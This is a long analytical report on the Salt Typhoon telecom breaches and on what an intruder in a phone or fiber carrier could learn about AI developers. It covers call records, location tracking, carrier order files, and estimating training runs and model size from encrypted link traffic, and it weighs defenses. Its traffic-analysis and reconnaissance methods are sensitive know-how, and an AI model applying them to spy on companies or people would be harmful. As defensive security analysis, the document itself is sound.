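Wiretaps affect few people, but carriers create call records for every customer. Besides the details of the call, a record usually contains identifiers for the phone and its SIM card, which let an analyst recognize a phone after its owner changes numbers.

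Estimates of how many records the hackers took are vague. Press accounts give a figure of more than a million users, mostly around Washington, but the November 2024 statement contains no count. US officials spoke of "a large tranche of call-record data", according to CNA. Senator Ron Wyden's July 2025 press release, *Senate Passes Wyden Bill to Release Unclassified Report on Phone Network Security*, refers to "a vast number of Americans" but qualifies this with "reportedly". If the press figure is right, the stolen records would cover relatively few of the engineers who work in and around San Francisco. They would be more likely to cover a developer's lobbyists and policy staff in Washington, including their calls to officials.

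The hackers captured the calls or texts of far fewer people. The Record's *Wyden to block Trump's CISA nominee until agency releases report* says that Wyden counts President Trump, Vice President Vance and "scores of other federal officials" among them, and that Vance has said his and Trump's communications were exposed. The FBI named no individuals when it confirmed the thefts, according to Klepper (2024), *Investigation into Chinese hacking reveals 'broad and significant' spying effort, FBI says*. None of these accounts mentions an employee of an AI developer. Officials described the victims as "primarily" involved in government or politics, so some may have worked in other fields, but this gives no reason to assume that they worked in AI.

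Carriers can locate phones in two main ways. A call record shows which cell site handled the call, and so roughly where the phone was at the time. The network also tracks roughly where a phone is between calls so that it can deliver the next one. An intruder who can query this information could follow someone who makes no calls. The precision depends on how far apart the cell sites are, since one site may cover a few streets in a city but many square miles in the countryside.

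Neuberger said only that the hackers could geolocate millions of people. Wyden wrote that they had "reportedly" done so, but his press release gave no evidence for this. In May 2024, CISA's top telecommunications security expert told the FCC of "numerous incidents of successful, unauthorized attempts" to access location data held by US carriers, though he did not attribute them to Salt Typhoon in the passages Wyden quoted. Gallagher quotes the 2022 CISA report, which the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) obtained through a lawsuit, as warning that US networks "can be readily compromised from anywhere in the world".

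For an AI developer, the location of employees' phones could matter more than their calls. If the phones of three engineers who specialize in cooling systems spend two weeks near the same rural cell site, the developer may be considering a data center there. The engineers could also be visiting a supplier, but the area is small enough for the intruder to check land purchases and building permits for signs of a data center.

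### What the Stanford study found in phone records

*Evaluating the privacy properties of telephone metadata* (Mayer, Mutchler and Mitchell, 2016) is the best public test of how much phone records reveal. The three Stanford researchers wrote an Android app, MetaPhone, and recruited 823 adult volunteers to install it. The app copied each phone's log of calls and texts, including the numbers, times, directions and lengths, but no audio or message text. The researchers also had the volunteers' Facebook data, which they could use to check some of their conclusions.

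Over eight months, the volunteers supplied records of 251,788 calls and 1,234,231 texts involving 62,229 phone numbers, according to PBS's *Your phone metadata is more revealing than you think*. That is about 306 calls and 1,500 texts per person, so the researchers did not have an unusually detailed picture of anyone's life.

The researchers first tried to identify the people behind the phone numbers. According to a summary of the study by SADO, a public defender's office in Michigan, they succeeded in finding names 82 percent of the time and the city where someone lived 57 percent of the time. They could also identify some participants' partners and the businesses participants called, which included hospitals, pharmacies, religious groups and legal services.

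The researchers then tried to infer something private about a small selection of participants. One had called a cardiologist, a local drugstore and the hotline for a device that monitors irregular heartbeats, so probably had an irregular heartbeat. Another had often called a gun dealer that advertised AR semiautomatic rifles, as well as the support line of a company that makes them, so probably owned one. Stanford News' *Stanford computer scientists show telephone metadata can reveal surprisingly sensitive personal information* (2016) describes both conclusions as likely. Each depended on a combination of calls, since a call to the drugstore alone would have revealed very little.

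The researchers also estimated that an NSA analyst starting from a single phone could examine the records of roughly 25,000 people. At the time, the NSA could examine the records of everyone a suspect had called, and of everyone those people had called. An intruder in one carrier's network would usually reach fewer, because he has full records only for that carrier's customers. If an engineer calls a friend who uses another carrier, the intruder sees that call but not the friend's other calls, unless he has hacked the second carrier too.

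Mayer and colleagues called their data "small and unrepresentative", in a passage quoted by Boing Boing (2016), and their machine-learning techniques "relatively rudimentary". They lacked subscriber records and cell-site locations, which they thought would allow better tests. A hacked carrier has both, so an intruder could do better than the Stanford team in this respect.

The study is weaker evidence about companies. It drew conclusions about individuals' health, hobbies and relationships, and nobody tested whether the same records would reveal an employer's plans. But these private facts may be useful enough to a foreign intelligence service. If it wants to recruit someone inside an AI developer, it would like to know which of the developer's engineers are ill, in debt or looking for another job.

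### A month of calls by twenty employees

The same reasoning can be applied to a company. In an invented example, 20 employees of an AI developer use a hacked phone carrier. Each makes or receives five calls per working day, for a total of 2,000 calls over a month of 20 working days. The intruder sets aside calls to friends, family and colleagues, looks up the remaining numbers, many of which belong to organizations and are easy to find online, and notices four patterns.

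| Calls during the month | Tempting conclusion | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|
| The head of purchasing has 34 calls with a chip supplier's sales office, 28 of them in one week | The developer is about to buy chips | A late delivery, faulty hardware or a persistent salesperson |
| The company's top lawyer calls a law firm known for export-control work nine times | The developer has an export-control problem | The firm also handles leases, hiring disputes and contracts |
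| The head of policy receives two 25-minute calls from a regulator | The regulator is investigating the developer | A consultation on a new rule, or preparation for a meeting |
| Six engineers speak to recruiters | Staff are about to leave | Recruiters call many engineers, and the developer may be hiring |

The direction and duration of the calls can help distinguish some of these explanations. If the supplier made nearly all 34 calls and most lasted under a minute, a persistent salesperson is likely. Long calls made by both sides fit a negotiation better, but they also fit an argument about a late delivery.

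The chip calls are weaker evidence of a deal if the same pattern often appears without one. Suppose the developer negotiates a large chip purchase in one month out of ten, and a burst of calls like this one occurs in 60 percent of those months and, because of deliveries and repairs, in 15 percent of the others. Out of 1,000 months, 60 would have both a deal and a burst (100 times 0.6), and 135 would have a burst without a deal (900 times 0.15). The chance of a deal, given the burst, is 60 out of 195, or about 31 percent. That is about three times the original 10 percent, but a deal is still less likely than not.

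A second clue could make a deal more likely. For example, the head of purchasing might call the company's lawyer straight after several of the supplier calls, and the lawyer might then call the law firm. If this sequence is five times as likely during a deal as during a repair dispute, the probability of a deal rises to about 69 percent. The intruder would then have a good lead, though he still wouldn't know the price, the quantity or the type of chip. The calculation assumes that he knows how often such patterns occur, which he can't learn from a single month of records. With a year of records, he could see whether 34 calls is a lot for this company.

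The recruiter calls are even easier to misread, because engineers at an AI developer hear from recruiters far more often than the average phone user. If 30 percent of them do so in a typical month, the intruder should expect to see six out of twenty. *MetaPhone* (Mutchler 2014), an early report on the Stanford data, found that about 10 percent of participants had called a recruiter or job placement service. An intruder who applied that rate to the twenty employees, and assumed each acted independently, would expect only two and put the chance of seeing six or more at about 1 percent. The intruder might then mistakenly conclude that something is wrong at the company.

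The same early report found that about 10 percent of participants had called legal services, so an ordinary employee's call to a law firm could easily concern a divorce or a house purchase. The calls in the example are stronger evidence because the company's top lawyer made them, but the firm's specialty still doesn't reveal the subject. A call to the direct line of a lawyer whose web page mentions only export controls would support a much stronger inference than a call to the switchboard.

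The regulator's calls are the hardest to interpret because large organizations often show a single main number for all outgoing calls. A call from the enforcement office could look identical to one from the office that arranges conferences.

Call records show who deals with whom more reliably than they show why. An intruder can be fairly confident from them that one employee buys chips and another handles regulators. He could then send the head of purchasing a convincing email that appears to come from the supplier, without knowing whether a deal was under way. The Salt Typhoon hackers could have used stolen call records this way against any company, but no public source shows that they did so against an AI developer.

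### Calls that leave no call record

Much of a company's conversation would be missing from the example. Calls over Zoom or Microsoft Teams, and calls and messages in apps such as Signal and WhatsApp, travel as internet data. The carrier doesn't set up these calls, so it creates no ordinary call record with the other person's number. An intruder can see when a phone exchanged data with the app's servers and how much, but can't tell from this who was on the other end.

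The U.S. Code classifies electronic messaging as an information service, and a company is not a telecommunications carrier under CALEA insofar as it provides such services. A messaging company therefore doesn't have to build the kind of wiretap function that a phone company does.

Apps such as Signal and WhatsApp use end-to-end encryption. Only the users' devices hold the keys, so neither the carrier nor the company that runs the app can read the messages or hear the calls. Ordinary text messages lack this protection, so an intruder who captures them at the carrier can read them, including any login codes that a company's systems send by text. Those codes could help an intruder who already has an employee's password.

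On 3 December 2024, CISA, the NSA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, Canada and New Zealand published guidance on how carriers should secure and monitor their networks (CISA, 2024). Later that month, CISA advised people at high risk, such as senior officials and politicians, to use only end-to-end encrypted communications. The later advice assumes that intruders might stay in the carriers' networks for some time, and it applies just as well to an AI developer's executives.

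Apps such as Signal help only if both sides use them, and the developer can't force a regulator or a supplier's sales office to do so. If the twenty employees in the example moved only their internal conversations to Signal, all four patterns in the table would remain visible. These apps also don't hide location, because the phone still connects to nearby cell sites whenever it's on.

### The dispute over mandated access

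In CALEA, Congress tried to balance three aims, listed in 3GPP's *Requirements of CALEA* (2002): a "narrowly focused" capability for authorized intercepts, the protection of privacy, and freedom to develop new services. Security researchers have argued for decades that the first aim undermines the second. Anyone with the right password, including a foreign spy, can use a built-in wiretap function as easily as a police officer can. The function also gathers information about investigations in a place that spies know to look for.

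Law-enforcement officials reply that they need wiretaps to solve some serious crimes, that a judge approves each one, and that an order is useless if the carrier can't carry it out. They think the answer to a break-in is to protect the wiretap systems better. According to Lewis, CALEA already requires carriers to guard intercept controls and data against unauthorized access, send the results to the authorities securely, and keep audit mechanisms.

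Both sides can cite Salt Typhoon as evidence. The hackers got into carriers mainly through stolen passwords and unpatched equipment, and there is no public evidence that they got in through a wiretap system. Carriers also keep call records for billing, so repealing CALEA would not have prevented their theft. Senator Ron Wyden blamed the damage on the carriers' failure to install updates and use multi-factor authentication, according to The Record. In a November 2025 letter with Senator Mark Warner, Wyden (2025) added that some carriers had reused the same credentials across network devices. These ordinary security failures support the officials' argument.

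But the researchers' objection doesn't depend on the hackers having entered through the wiretap system. It also covers what intruders find once inside, and the confirmed copying of court-order information is an example. The 2026 breach at the FBI suggests that better protection at the carriers is not enough, because the data was exposed at the receiving end, reportedly through a vendor. Every place that holds surveillance data needs the same protection.

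Carriers also seem unlikely to provide that protection on their own. Lewis estimates from public documents that major banks spend 6 to 12 percent of their technology budgets on cybersecurity, while major carriers spend 3 to 5 percent. He supported an FCC attempt to base cybersecurity requirements on CALEA, if the commission designed them carefully. By November 2025, FCC chair Brendan Carr had announced plans to reverse that effort, according to the letter from Wyden and Warner.

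FBI officials and researchers disagree most sharply about encrypted apps. The officials favor what they call "responsibly managed" encryption, which would let a provider hand over readable messages when a court orders it. Researchers answer that the provider would then need a way to read its customers' messages, and that intruders would target that access just as they targeted the carriers. An AI developer whose staff discuss chip orders on Signal today is protected from a hacked carrier partly because Signal's operator has no way to read their messages that an intruder could exploit.

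## What AI developers lease from carriers and what each service exposes

Carriers sell several kinds of data line, which differ mainly in how much of the equipment the carrier runs. An intruder in the carrier's systems can read only what that equipment measures and what the carrier's staff have recorded. So a developer that leases bare fiber exposes very little about its traffic, while one that buys a fully managed network may expose almost everything except the content. In both cases the carrier keeps records about the line itself, which can be more useful to a spy than the traffic.

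### From bare fiber to internet access

With dark fiber, the carrier supplies glass strands, and the customer attaches its own lasers, receivers and routers. Lumen's annual report to US securities regulators, *Form 10-K* (2026), calls the technology "highly secure". That is fair with respect to traffic, because the carrier has no router port on the line where an intruder could mirror data or read traffic counters. An intruder can still find out where the strands run and, because carriers test their cables for cuts, whether the cable has a break.

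Light fades as it travels through fiber, so a link between cities needs an amplifier roughly every 50 miles, often in a hut that the carrier owns. Some customers install their own amplifiers there, and others pay the carrier to run them. Lumen designs such networks for customers and sometimes manages them.

An intruder who reaches the controls of a carrier-run amplifier can read the light level, which can show when a developer adds channels but not when it sends more data over existing ones. Optical transmitters shine constantly, with or without data, so the level stays the same when the developer starts a large transfer. If the developer goes from ten equally bright channels on a strand to twenty, the level doubles, and the intruder can conclude that the developer has installed more capacity. Some operators fill unused channels with meaningless light to keep the system stable, which hides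 the addition of new channels too.

With a wavelength service, the carrier lights the fiber and gives the customer one channel of fixed capacity, commonly 100 or 400 gigabits per second. The carrier's optical equipment records whether the port is working and how many errors have occurred, and much of it also counts the bytes that enter, but it doesn't process internet addresses. Ordinary encryption doesn't hide the byte count, because the equipment can still distinguish packets from the gaps between them. Some encryption devices scramble the whole signal, including the gaps, into a stream that runs constantly at full speed. If the carrier's service accepts such a stream, the byte count no longer shows how heavily the customer uses the line.

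On an Ethernet private line, the carrier's switches forward the customer's packets from one site to the other. An intruder can count, measure and copy the packets and read their hardware addresses. The customer can use MACsec, a standard that encrypts everything after the hardware addresses, including the internet addresses. MACsec adds at most 32 bytes to each packet, normally the same number on a given line, so an intruder can subtract them to get the original size.

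A carrier-managed private network connects many sites. Most carriers build it with Multiprotocol Label Switching (MPLS), in which routers forward packets according to short labels. To direct traffic between sites, the provider edge router keeps a separate table for each customer that lists which internal addresses are at which site. An intruder who reads the table gets a list of the customer's sites, and a new block of addresses in a new city suggests that the customer is opening a site there. If the customer builds its own encrypted tunnels between the sites, the table contains only the addresses of the tunnel ends.

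The August 2025 advisory covers this service in more detail than the others. In it, NSA, CISA and FBI say the hackers may have run router commands for managing these per-customer tables. The agencies say the hackers may also have targeted MPLS settings and the sessions in which routers reserve capacity along a path.

Internet transit connects the developer to the rest of the internet. An intruder with flow records can list the IP addresses that exchange data with the developer. Encryption does less here because the developer controls only one end of the connection. It can hide what its users send but not their addresses, which the network needs to deliver packets.

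| Service | Who runs the equipment | What an intruder in the carrier's systems can read | What customer-run encryption removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark fiber | The customer, sometimes with carrier-run amplifiers | Cable faults; light levels if the carrier runs the amplifiers | None of this, though it protects the content from anyone who taps the cable |
| Wavelength service | The carrier runs the optical equipment, the customer the routers | Port status, light levels, errors and often byte counts | Content; also the pattern of use, if the encrypted signal always runs at full speed |
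| Ethernet private line | The carrier runs the switches | Port status, byte counts, packet sizes and times, hardware addresses, unencrypted content | Content and internet addresses |
| Carrier-managed private network (MPLS) | The carrier runs the routers, often including the customer edge router | Byte counts, packet sizes and times, internal addresses, the list of sites, unencrypted content | Content and internal addresses, but not the tunnel ends, sizes or times |
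| Internet transit | The carrier runs the routers up to the customer's line | Byte counts, packet sizes and times, addresses at both ends, unencrypted content | Content; internal addresses too, on tunnels between the developer's own sites |

The largest new links probably use the services near the top of the table. Lumen expects sales of dark fiber and optical wavelengths to grow, describes Ethernet and private data networks as mature, and manages its old private lines to generate cash. AI developers that lease the newer services expose less traffic to the carrier than companies did on older networks, but they create just as much paperwork.

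### What the carrier's own files contain

An order for a new line gives the customer's name, the two addresses and the capacity, and often the floor and room at each end and the date the customer wants service. Engineers then draw a route map. After installation, the billing system charges for the line every month. Each fault produces a ticket with times, the names of the people who dealt with it and often the phone numbers of the customer's engineers.

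More than one company often holds these records. Lumen leases a large part of its fiber from other communications companies, so an order with Lumen may lead to a second order with a carrier the customer has never dealt with. The second carrier may not learn who the customer is, but it usually needs at least one of the addresses.

An order can reveal a site months before the site carries any traffic. Suppose that in March an AI developer orders eight wavelengths of 400 gigabits per second between its data center near Dallas and a construction site in rural Kansas, four on each of two separate routes, with service starting on 1 October. No traffic will flow until then, and for most of that time an intruder would have no port counter to read. But an intruder who finds the order in March learns the new building's address, its approximate opening date and the name of the company behind it.

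He can also guess what the building is for. The eight channels total 3.2 terabits per second, which is 3,200 times what an office of 1,000 people would need if each averaged one megabit per second. That capacity and the second route strongly suggest a data center.

The intruder can learn much less from the order about the size of the data center. If the developer wants either route to carry the full load when the other fails, it plans to use only half of the capacity, or 1.6 terabits per second. It may also have bought room for growth. The intruder can't tell how many chips the building will hold, or whether it will be used to train models, serve users or store backups.

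Later entries can be as useful to the intruder as the original order. In August, the carrier's project manager notes that the customer has asked to move the start date to mid-December because the building has no power yet. The intruder now knows about a delay of ten or eleven weeks and its cause, possibly before the developer's investors do. Price quotes are a less reliable guide to the developer's plans. A developer choosing between three sites may ask for quotes on all of them, and only a firm order shows which one it picked.

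No public evidence shows that the hackers took records like these. The August 2025 advisory lists customer records only as a possible target and doesn't mention orders, fault tickets or bills. The agencies did see the hackers use the logins of automated tools, such as those that archive router settings, to find and enter other devices. But order and billing databases usually run on separate office systems, and the agencies don't report that the hackers got into them.

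A Lumen spokesman told TechCrunch there was "no evidence that customer data was accessed" in the Salt Typhoon breach, according to Security Affairs. This is some evidence against such a loss, but "customer data" could mean anything from phone subscribers' details to the full order book, and the hackers routinely deleted logs.

Thieves other than Salt Typhoon can also reach a carrier's office files. Someone had unauthorized access to Lumen's IT network between 15 November and 4 December 2024, and the company did not learn of it until 17 January 2025, according to BeyondMachines' *Lumen Technologies reports data breach affecting customer information* (2025). The breach may have been unrelated to Salt Typhoon.

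### Lumen's contracts with AI companies

Lumen has admitted a breach and is also a major supplier of fiber to AI companies. It sells them custom networks, called Private Connectivity Fabric, that include dedicated access to existing fiber routes (Fierce Network, *Lumen and Meta partner to drive AI network expansion*). IEEE ComSoc's *Lumen launches Multi-Cloud Gateway (MCGW) and expands metro fiber network* (2026) values Lumen's deals with companies including Amazon Web Services and Meta at about $8.5 billion and links them to training AI models.

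Lumen already supplies Amazon, Google Cloud, Meta and Microsoft, according to Fierce Network's *Lumen says neoclouds now fuel its enterprise growth*, and its chief financial officer, Chris Stansbury, said about 15 customers accounted for the first $9 billion. An intruder who wanted to know where America's largest AI companies were building would need to look at only about 15 customer accounts.

In February 2026, Lumen (2026) put the total at nearly $13 billion and announced that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had chosen it to expand its fiber network across North America. The announcement gives no sites, routes or capacities and doesn't specify whether Anthropic will light the fiber itself. According to the summary of Fox Business' interview *Lumen CEO explains partnership with Anthropic for AI services* (2026), chief executive Kate Johnson describes connecting Anthropic's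 data centers with both the fiber network and "programmable network capabilities". A carrier can't program unlit fiber, so Lumen may run some of the equipment.

The business relationship is therefore public, but Lumen's files would also give an intruder the addresses and dates. They would cover routes that don't exist yet, since Lumen plans to expand from 17 million miles of intercity fiber at the end of 2025 to 47 million by the end of 2028 and about 58 million by 2031. These figures count each strand separately, so 100 miles of cable with 500 strands counts as 50,000 fiber miles.

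The breach Lumen admitted became public in 2024, more than a year before Lumen announced the Anthropic contract. So the hackers could have copied plans for Anthropic's network only if the plans already existed at the time of the breach, or if they stayed in Lumen's systems or came back.

Many of Lumen's customers don't develop leading models. In its proxy statement, Lumen (2026) attributes the deals to the largest cloud companies, social platforms, AI companies and "neo clouds". Neo clouds are smaller firms, such as CoreWeave, Lambda and Nebius, that rent out AI chips. Stansbury declined to say which of them are customers. If an AI developer rents chips from one of these firms, only that firm's name may appear on the carrier's order.

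### Developers inside a cloud provider's network

Microsoft has gone further than most companies in building a private network for AI. Its *Infinite scale* (2025) explains that large training jobs are outgrowing the power and space of a single facility, so the company has built a dedicated optical network to connect several. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* says that some of the fiber is new and some is older fiber that the company had acquired years earlier and repurposed. The company reports 120,000 miles of fiber, which increased its total by more than 25 percent in one year.

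A hacked carrier has no traffic counters on fiber that Microsoft lights. But IEEE ComSoc reports that Microsoft still uses Lumen's custom fiber product between data centers, so Lumen would have route maps and fault tickets for those stretches even if it can't measure the traffic.

Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft’s Fairwater Atlanta and the Rise of the Distributed AI Supercomputer* reports that Microsoft doesn't share the network with general cloud traffic. This weakens secrecy, because an intruder who managed to measure a link wouldn't have to separate the AI traffic from email, video and backups, as they would on a shared network. How much they could learn depends on how the sites synchronize during training.

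A developer that works inside such a network leases little from carriers directly. For example, Microsoft's AI data centers run some of OpenAI's work, according to Microsoft's *Inside the world’s most powerful AI datacenter*. When OpenAI's data moves between two of those sites, it travels on Microsoft's fiber, and any carrier involved has a contract with Microsoft. An intruder in the carrier might learn that Microsoft is adding capacity in Wisconsin, but the order wouldn't show whether the capacity is for OpenAI, Microsoft's own researchers or another customer.

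The developer still needs internet and phone service for its offices, and these remain exposed as usual. It also has to trust the cloud provider, which knows far more about its work than a carrier could.

### The reports about Comcast and Digital Realty

Two US agencies had listed the internet provider Comcast and the data-center operator Digital Realty as likely victims of Salt Typhoon, Nextgov reported in June 2025 in *US agencies assessed Chinese telecom hackers likely hit data center*. Digital Realty houses other companies' servers in more than 300 data centers, and its website lists Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, IBM, Microsoft and Nvidia among its customers.

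The report relies on three anonymous people. Two of them said the National Security Agency had determined that Comcast was likely affected, and only the third said that CISA had recorded Digital Realty as potentially compromised. Nextgov also found that the agencies' lists of victims differed, so a company's presence on one list doesn't prove that it was breached.

Comcast told Nextgov that it had worked with the government, monitored its network closely and "found no evidence that Salt Typhoon has impacted our enterprise network". Digital Realty didn't respond to several requests for comment. The NSA and CISA declined to comment on the companies, and the FBI didn't reply.

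A month later, Claims Journal carried a Bloomberg report that the security company Recorded Future had found hacked devices at internet addresses belonging to seven telecommunications companies, including Comcast, and had tracked the devices communicating with the hackers' systems. Recorded Future thought the devices probably belonged to the companies' clients. Comcast agreed that the device at its address belonged to a client and repeated that it had found no sign of Salt Typhoon in its own network.

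The dates make it less likely that the NSA mistook a client's router for Comcast's, at least if that router was the one Recorded Future found. Recorded Future's cases began in February 2025, but one of Nextgov's sources said CISA should have been contacting both companies since December 2024. The agencies therefore seem to have relied on earlier information, which they haven't disclosed.

An AI developer that leases a line from Comcast can take the two reports as a warning about its own router as much as the carrier's. Pete Renals of the security company Palo Alto Networks told Bloomberg that carriers' clients are often the hackers' real targets.

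The report about Digital Realty would matter more to AI developers if true, but the evidence for it is weaker. In a shared data center, customers connect to one another with short cables inside the building. Eric Hanselman, an analyst at S&P Global Market Intelligence, told Nextgov that intruders there might be able to monitor traffic that never reaches the internet backbone, such as data moving from storage into a cloud. He thought this traffic "might have less robust protections" for that reason. An intruder in the operator's office systems might find customer lists and cable orders, while one in its switches could see some customers' packets. Nobody has said publicly which of these systems, if any, the hackers reached.

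### What a customer can change

The cheapest protection is for the customer to hold its own encryption keys. Many carriers sell encryption as an extra that runs on their own equipment. It protects against someone who taps the cable between two of the carrier's buildings, but not against an intruder who controls the equipment at either end. Lumen also sells networks whose edge routers it manages alone or together with the customer, and customers of these networks need to find out who can access the keys. A developer that encrypts traffic on its own device, and gives the carrier no login to it, doesn't have to rely on the carrier's security to keep the content secret. The same device can protect the short cables Hanselman worries about.

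A developer that lights its own fiber removes most of what an intruder could measure, though the carrier still has the route map and opens a ticket when the cable is cut. The developer has to buy optical equipment, find space for amplifiers and employ people who can repair them, so lighting its own fiber makes sense mainly on busy routes between data centers. An office that needs ten gigabits per second would hardly justify it.

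Orders are the hardest part to protect, because the carrier needs accurate information to install the line. The developer can place the order through a subsidiary or cloud provider, describe the site by a code name, and leave out the reason for a date or a delay. It can also order spare capacity at the start, so that later upgrades don't each add an entry to the carrier's files. The spare capacity costs money every month and makes the first order look larger.

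Dividing the work among several carriers keeps any one of them from having the complete plan, but each still has the building's address. If one carrier supplies the line from Dallas and another the line from Chicago, an intruder can find the address in Kansas by breaking into either one. The developer can order under a subsidiary's name, but it still has to give the real address to the crew that brings in the cable, and the name helps only until an intruder looks up who owns the land.

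## What volume and timing on an encrypted link show about AI training

An intruder in a carrier's network can read the order and bills for a leased line between two data centers and, once the line is in service, measure its traffic. If the developer encrypts the line properly, the intruder can learn from the traffic only how much data crosses in each direction and when. Two sites that train one model together produce very regular traffic, so the volume and timing alone can be informative.

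Meta, like Microsoft, connects sites to train one model. Since Llama 4, it has trained models on about 100,000 chips spread over several buildings, as Li, Golden and colleagues report in *ScaleAcross Explorer* (2026). A Microsoft executive quoted in Lockwood's *Multicluster training* puts the capacity of the company's long-distance AI network at up to 400 terabits per second (Tbit/s). Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a hypothetical 10-gigawatt training run at 23 sites, joined by 4,800 kilometers of fiber. An intruder can measure traffic on such links only where the carrier's equipment counts the data, so not on fiber that the developer runs with its own equipment.

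### What crosses between two training sites

A large language model consists of parameters, numbers that training adjusts in small steps. In each step, the chips run a batch of text through the model and calculate a gradient, which shows how to change each parameter. With data parallelism, the usual way to divide this work between sites, each site processes different text. The sites then have to combine their gradients, or they would end up with different models.

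An observer sees a burst of traffic in both directions, a quieter period while the chips compute, and then the next burst. The pattern can repeat for weeks. *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model for 54 days.

Meta's setup spreads the parameters over all the chips, so both gradients and parameters cross between buildings. Li and colleagues report that 11.3 percent of all traffic crosses between buildings. The chips start sending one layer's gradients while still computing the next layer's, which makes the bursts longer and flatter. Other ways of dividing the work need constant communication between chips, and NVIDIA advises against using them over the long distances between data centers.

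A checkpoint is a saved copy of the training state, from which the developer can restart after a failure. It contains the parameters and usually running averages that the training method keeps for each one. At 12 bytes per parameter, a checkpoint of a model with one trillion parameters is 12 terabytes. If the developer stores copies at another site, an observer sees occasional large transfers in one direction.

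Keysight, which sells network test equipment, describes traffic inside a cluster in *From Single Collective to Epoch-Aware Testing* (2026). At the end of each pass through the training data, there is a burst of checkpoint traffic, followed by a pause of 5 to 30 seconds. Developers of large language models often save checkpoints on a fixed schedule instead, since a single pass through the data can take weeks.

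Training datasets also produce long, steady flows in one direction. A petabyte of video takes about five and a half hours to move at 400 gigabits per second. Such flows are hard to interpret even for the company that stores the data. At the storage provider Backblaze, the share of traffic from cloud companies and firms that rent out AI chips fell from 36.4 percent in the last quarter of 2025 to 25.5 percent in the first quarter of 2026, though AI-related traffic rose again in March. Fierce Network's *AI 'elephant flows' challenge networks, Backblaze data shows* (2026) offers two possible explanations, a winter lull in AI projects and customers having already copied the datasets they needed. The share could also have fallen partly because other customers' traffic grew.

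When training ends, the developer copies the model's parameters, or weights, to the sites that will serve users. Ten serving sites would mean ten transfers of the same size, probably within a few hours or days. An intruder would have to watch several of the links to recognize this pattern, and could still miss it if each site passes the weights to the next, because the transfers would then leave from different places.

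### From parameters to bytes

For two sites that exchange full updates, the basic relation is:

bytes sent each way per exchange = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

The relation assumes that each site first adds up its own gradients, so that only one combined copy crosses the link. It also fits how Li and colleagues estimate traffic between buildings. For each layer of a Llama-style model, they give the amount exchanged per step as roughly 4H² + 3HF, divided among the chips that share the layer, where H is the width of the model and F is the width of the layer's feed-forward part. The layer has approximately 4H² + 3HF parameters.

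Each time sites exchange updates to a model with one trillion parameters, stored at 2 bytes each, they send 2 terabytes in each direction. That is 16 terabits, which a 4 Tbit/s link carries in a 4-second burst. If the sites exchange updates every 20 seconds, the average rate is 0.8 Tbit/s.

A carrier that reads its counter every five minutes records 15 of these bursts as a single total of 30 terabytes, and the next reading is the same. An intruder who has only these readings can't tell whether the link carried 15 bursts of 2 terabytes, 30 bursts of 1 terabyte, or a steady flow.

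A hacker reading five-minute traffic totals might be able to work out the size of each burst if the interval between bursts doesn't divide evenly into five minutes. With an exchange every 21 seconds, some totals cover 14 bursts and others 15, so most come to either 28 or 30 terabytes, and the difference is the size of one burst. This method needs very regular, short bursts and a link that carries almost nothing else. Meta's practice of sending gradients during the computation would make the difference harder to detect.

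If the sites exchange updates only every 2,000 seconds, the same counter shows separate peaks of 2 terabytes, six or seven readings apart, with almost no traffic between them. The intruder can read the size of each exchange from its peak and find the interval by averaging the gaps over a day. A developer whose sites exchange updates less often may therefore reveal more to someone with a slow counter.

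### Working backwards to the model

Even a perfect measurement of a burst's size gives only the product of two unknowns, the number of parameters and the bytes used for each. Two terabytes could be one trillion parameters at 2 bytes each, 500 billion at 4 bytes, or four trillion at 4 bits. The intruder can guess that the developer follows common practice, but the plausible parameter counts still range over a factor of eight.

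The number of parameters is also a poor guide to how much computing a model needs. Many large models use a mixture of experts, in which each piece of text passes through only a few of the model's parts. Adding experts increases the size of the exchanges between sites much more than it increases the computation. An intruder who estimated the number of parameters correctly might still overestimate how much the developer was spending on training.

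Compression and partial updates can cause much larger errors in his estimate. In the DiLoCo training method, each site trains alone for many steps and then sends only the accumulated change. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) explains that exchanging once every H steps divides the total traffic by H but leaves each burst as large as before. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) describes a later version that also makes the bursts smaller. It sends one part of the model at a time, compresses the changes to 4 bits per parameter and spreads the transfer over several computation steps. The paper reports similar training results with 400 times less bandwidth than ordinary data parallelism. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* puts the reduction at about 100 times.

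Compressing the trillion-parameter model's full update to 4 bits per parameter reduces it to 500 gigabytes. If the developer divides it into 20 parts and sends one every 100 seconds, each part is 25 gigabytes and the average rate is 2 gigabits per second. An intruder who mistook one part for a complete update at 2 bytes per parameter would estimate that the model has 12.5 billion parameters, one-eightieth of the actual number.

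Google DeepMind (2026) trained a model of that size, with 12 billion parameters, across four US regions, using only 2 to 5 gigabits per second of long-distance capacity. At 2 bytes per parameter, one full copy is 24 gigabytes, almost the same size as one part of the trillion-parameter model, so someone watching the link could not distinguish the two models by transfer size alone.

Meta considers only lossless compression in practice, because lossy methods could interfere with its machine-learning teams' tuning and debugging. An intruder who knew a developer had this policy could rule out most forms of compression. The intruder might learn of the policy from job advertisements or research papers, but not from the carrier's network.

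The formula fails altogether if the developer uses pipeline parallelism between sites, which puts the first layers of the model at one site and the later layers at another. The first site processes the text and sends its intermediate results, called activations, to the second site, which sends back gradients for those activations. Each transfer is roughly 2 bytes × the width of the model × the length of the text × the number of texts sent together. For one text of 8,192 tokens (words or parts of words) and a width of 16,384, that is about 268 megabytes. Doubling the number of layers at both sites roughly doubles the number of parameters but doesn't change the size of the transfer.

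Pipeline traffic can also mislead an intruder about timing. *Improving training time and GPU utilization* (2024) tested pipelines across data centers and found idle periods within a single training step, including between the small batches that make up the step. An intruder who treated every gap in the traffic as the end of a step would count too many steps.

The measurements are even harder to interpret when several jobs share a link. If a smaller job sends half a terabyte every seven seconds alongside the trillion-parameter job, a five-minute reading averages about 51 terabytes. An intruder who assumed a single job with 20-second exchanges would calculate 3.4 terabytes per exchange and conclude that the model has 1.7 trillion parameters. Packet timing could help the intruder separate the two jobs, if it can be collected.

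A developer that divides the traffic between two carriers hides part of each exchange from both. The carrier with 60 percent of the traffic sees 1.2 terabytes per burst, which suggests 600 billion parameters. The bursts have the same timing on both links, so either carrier could still see when training starts and stops. *Heimdallr* (2025), a study of how to identify the control systems of company networks from encrypted traffic, discusses a similar defense. Spreading traffic over many routes may leave an observer with too little data, but it doesn't remove the pattern.

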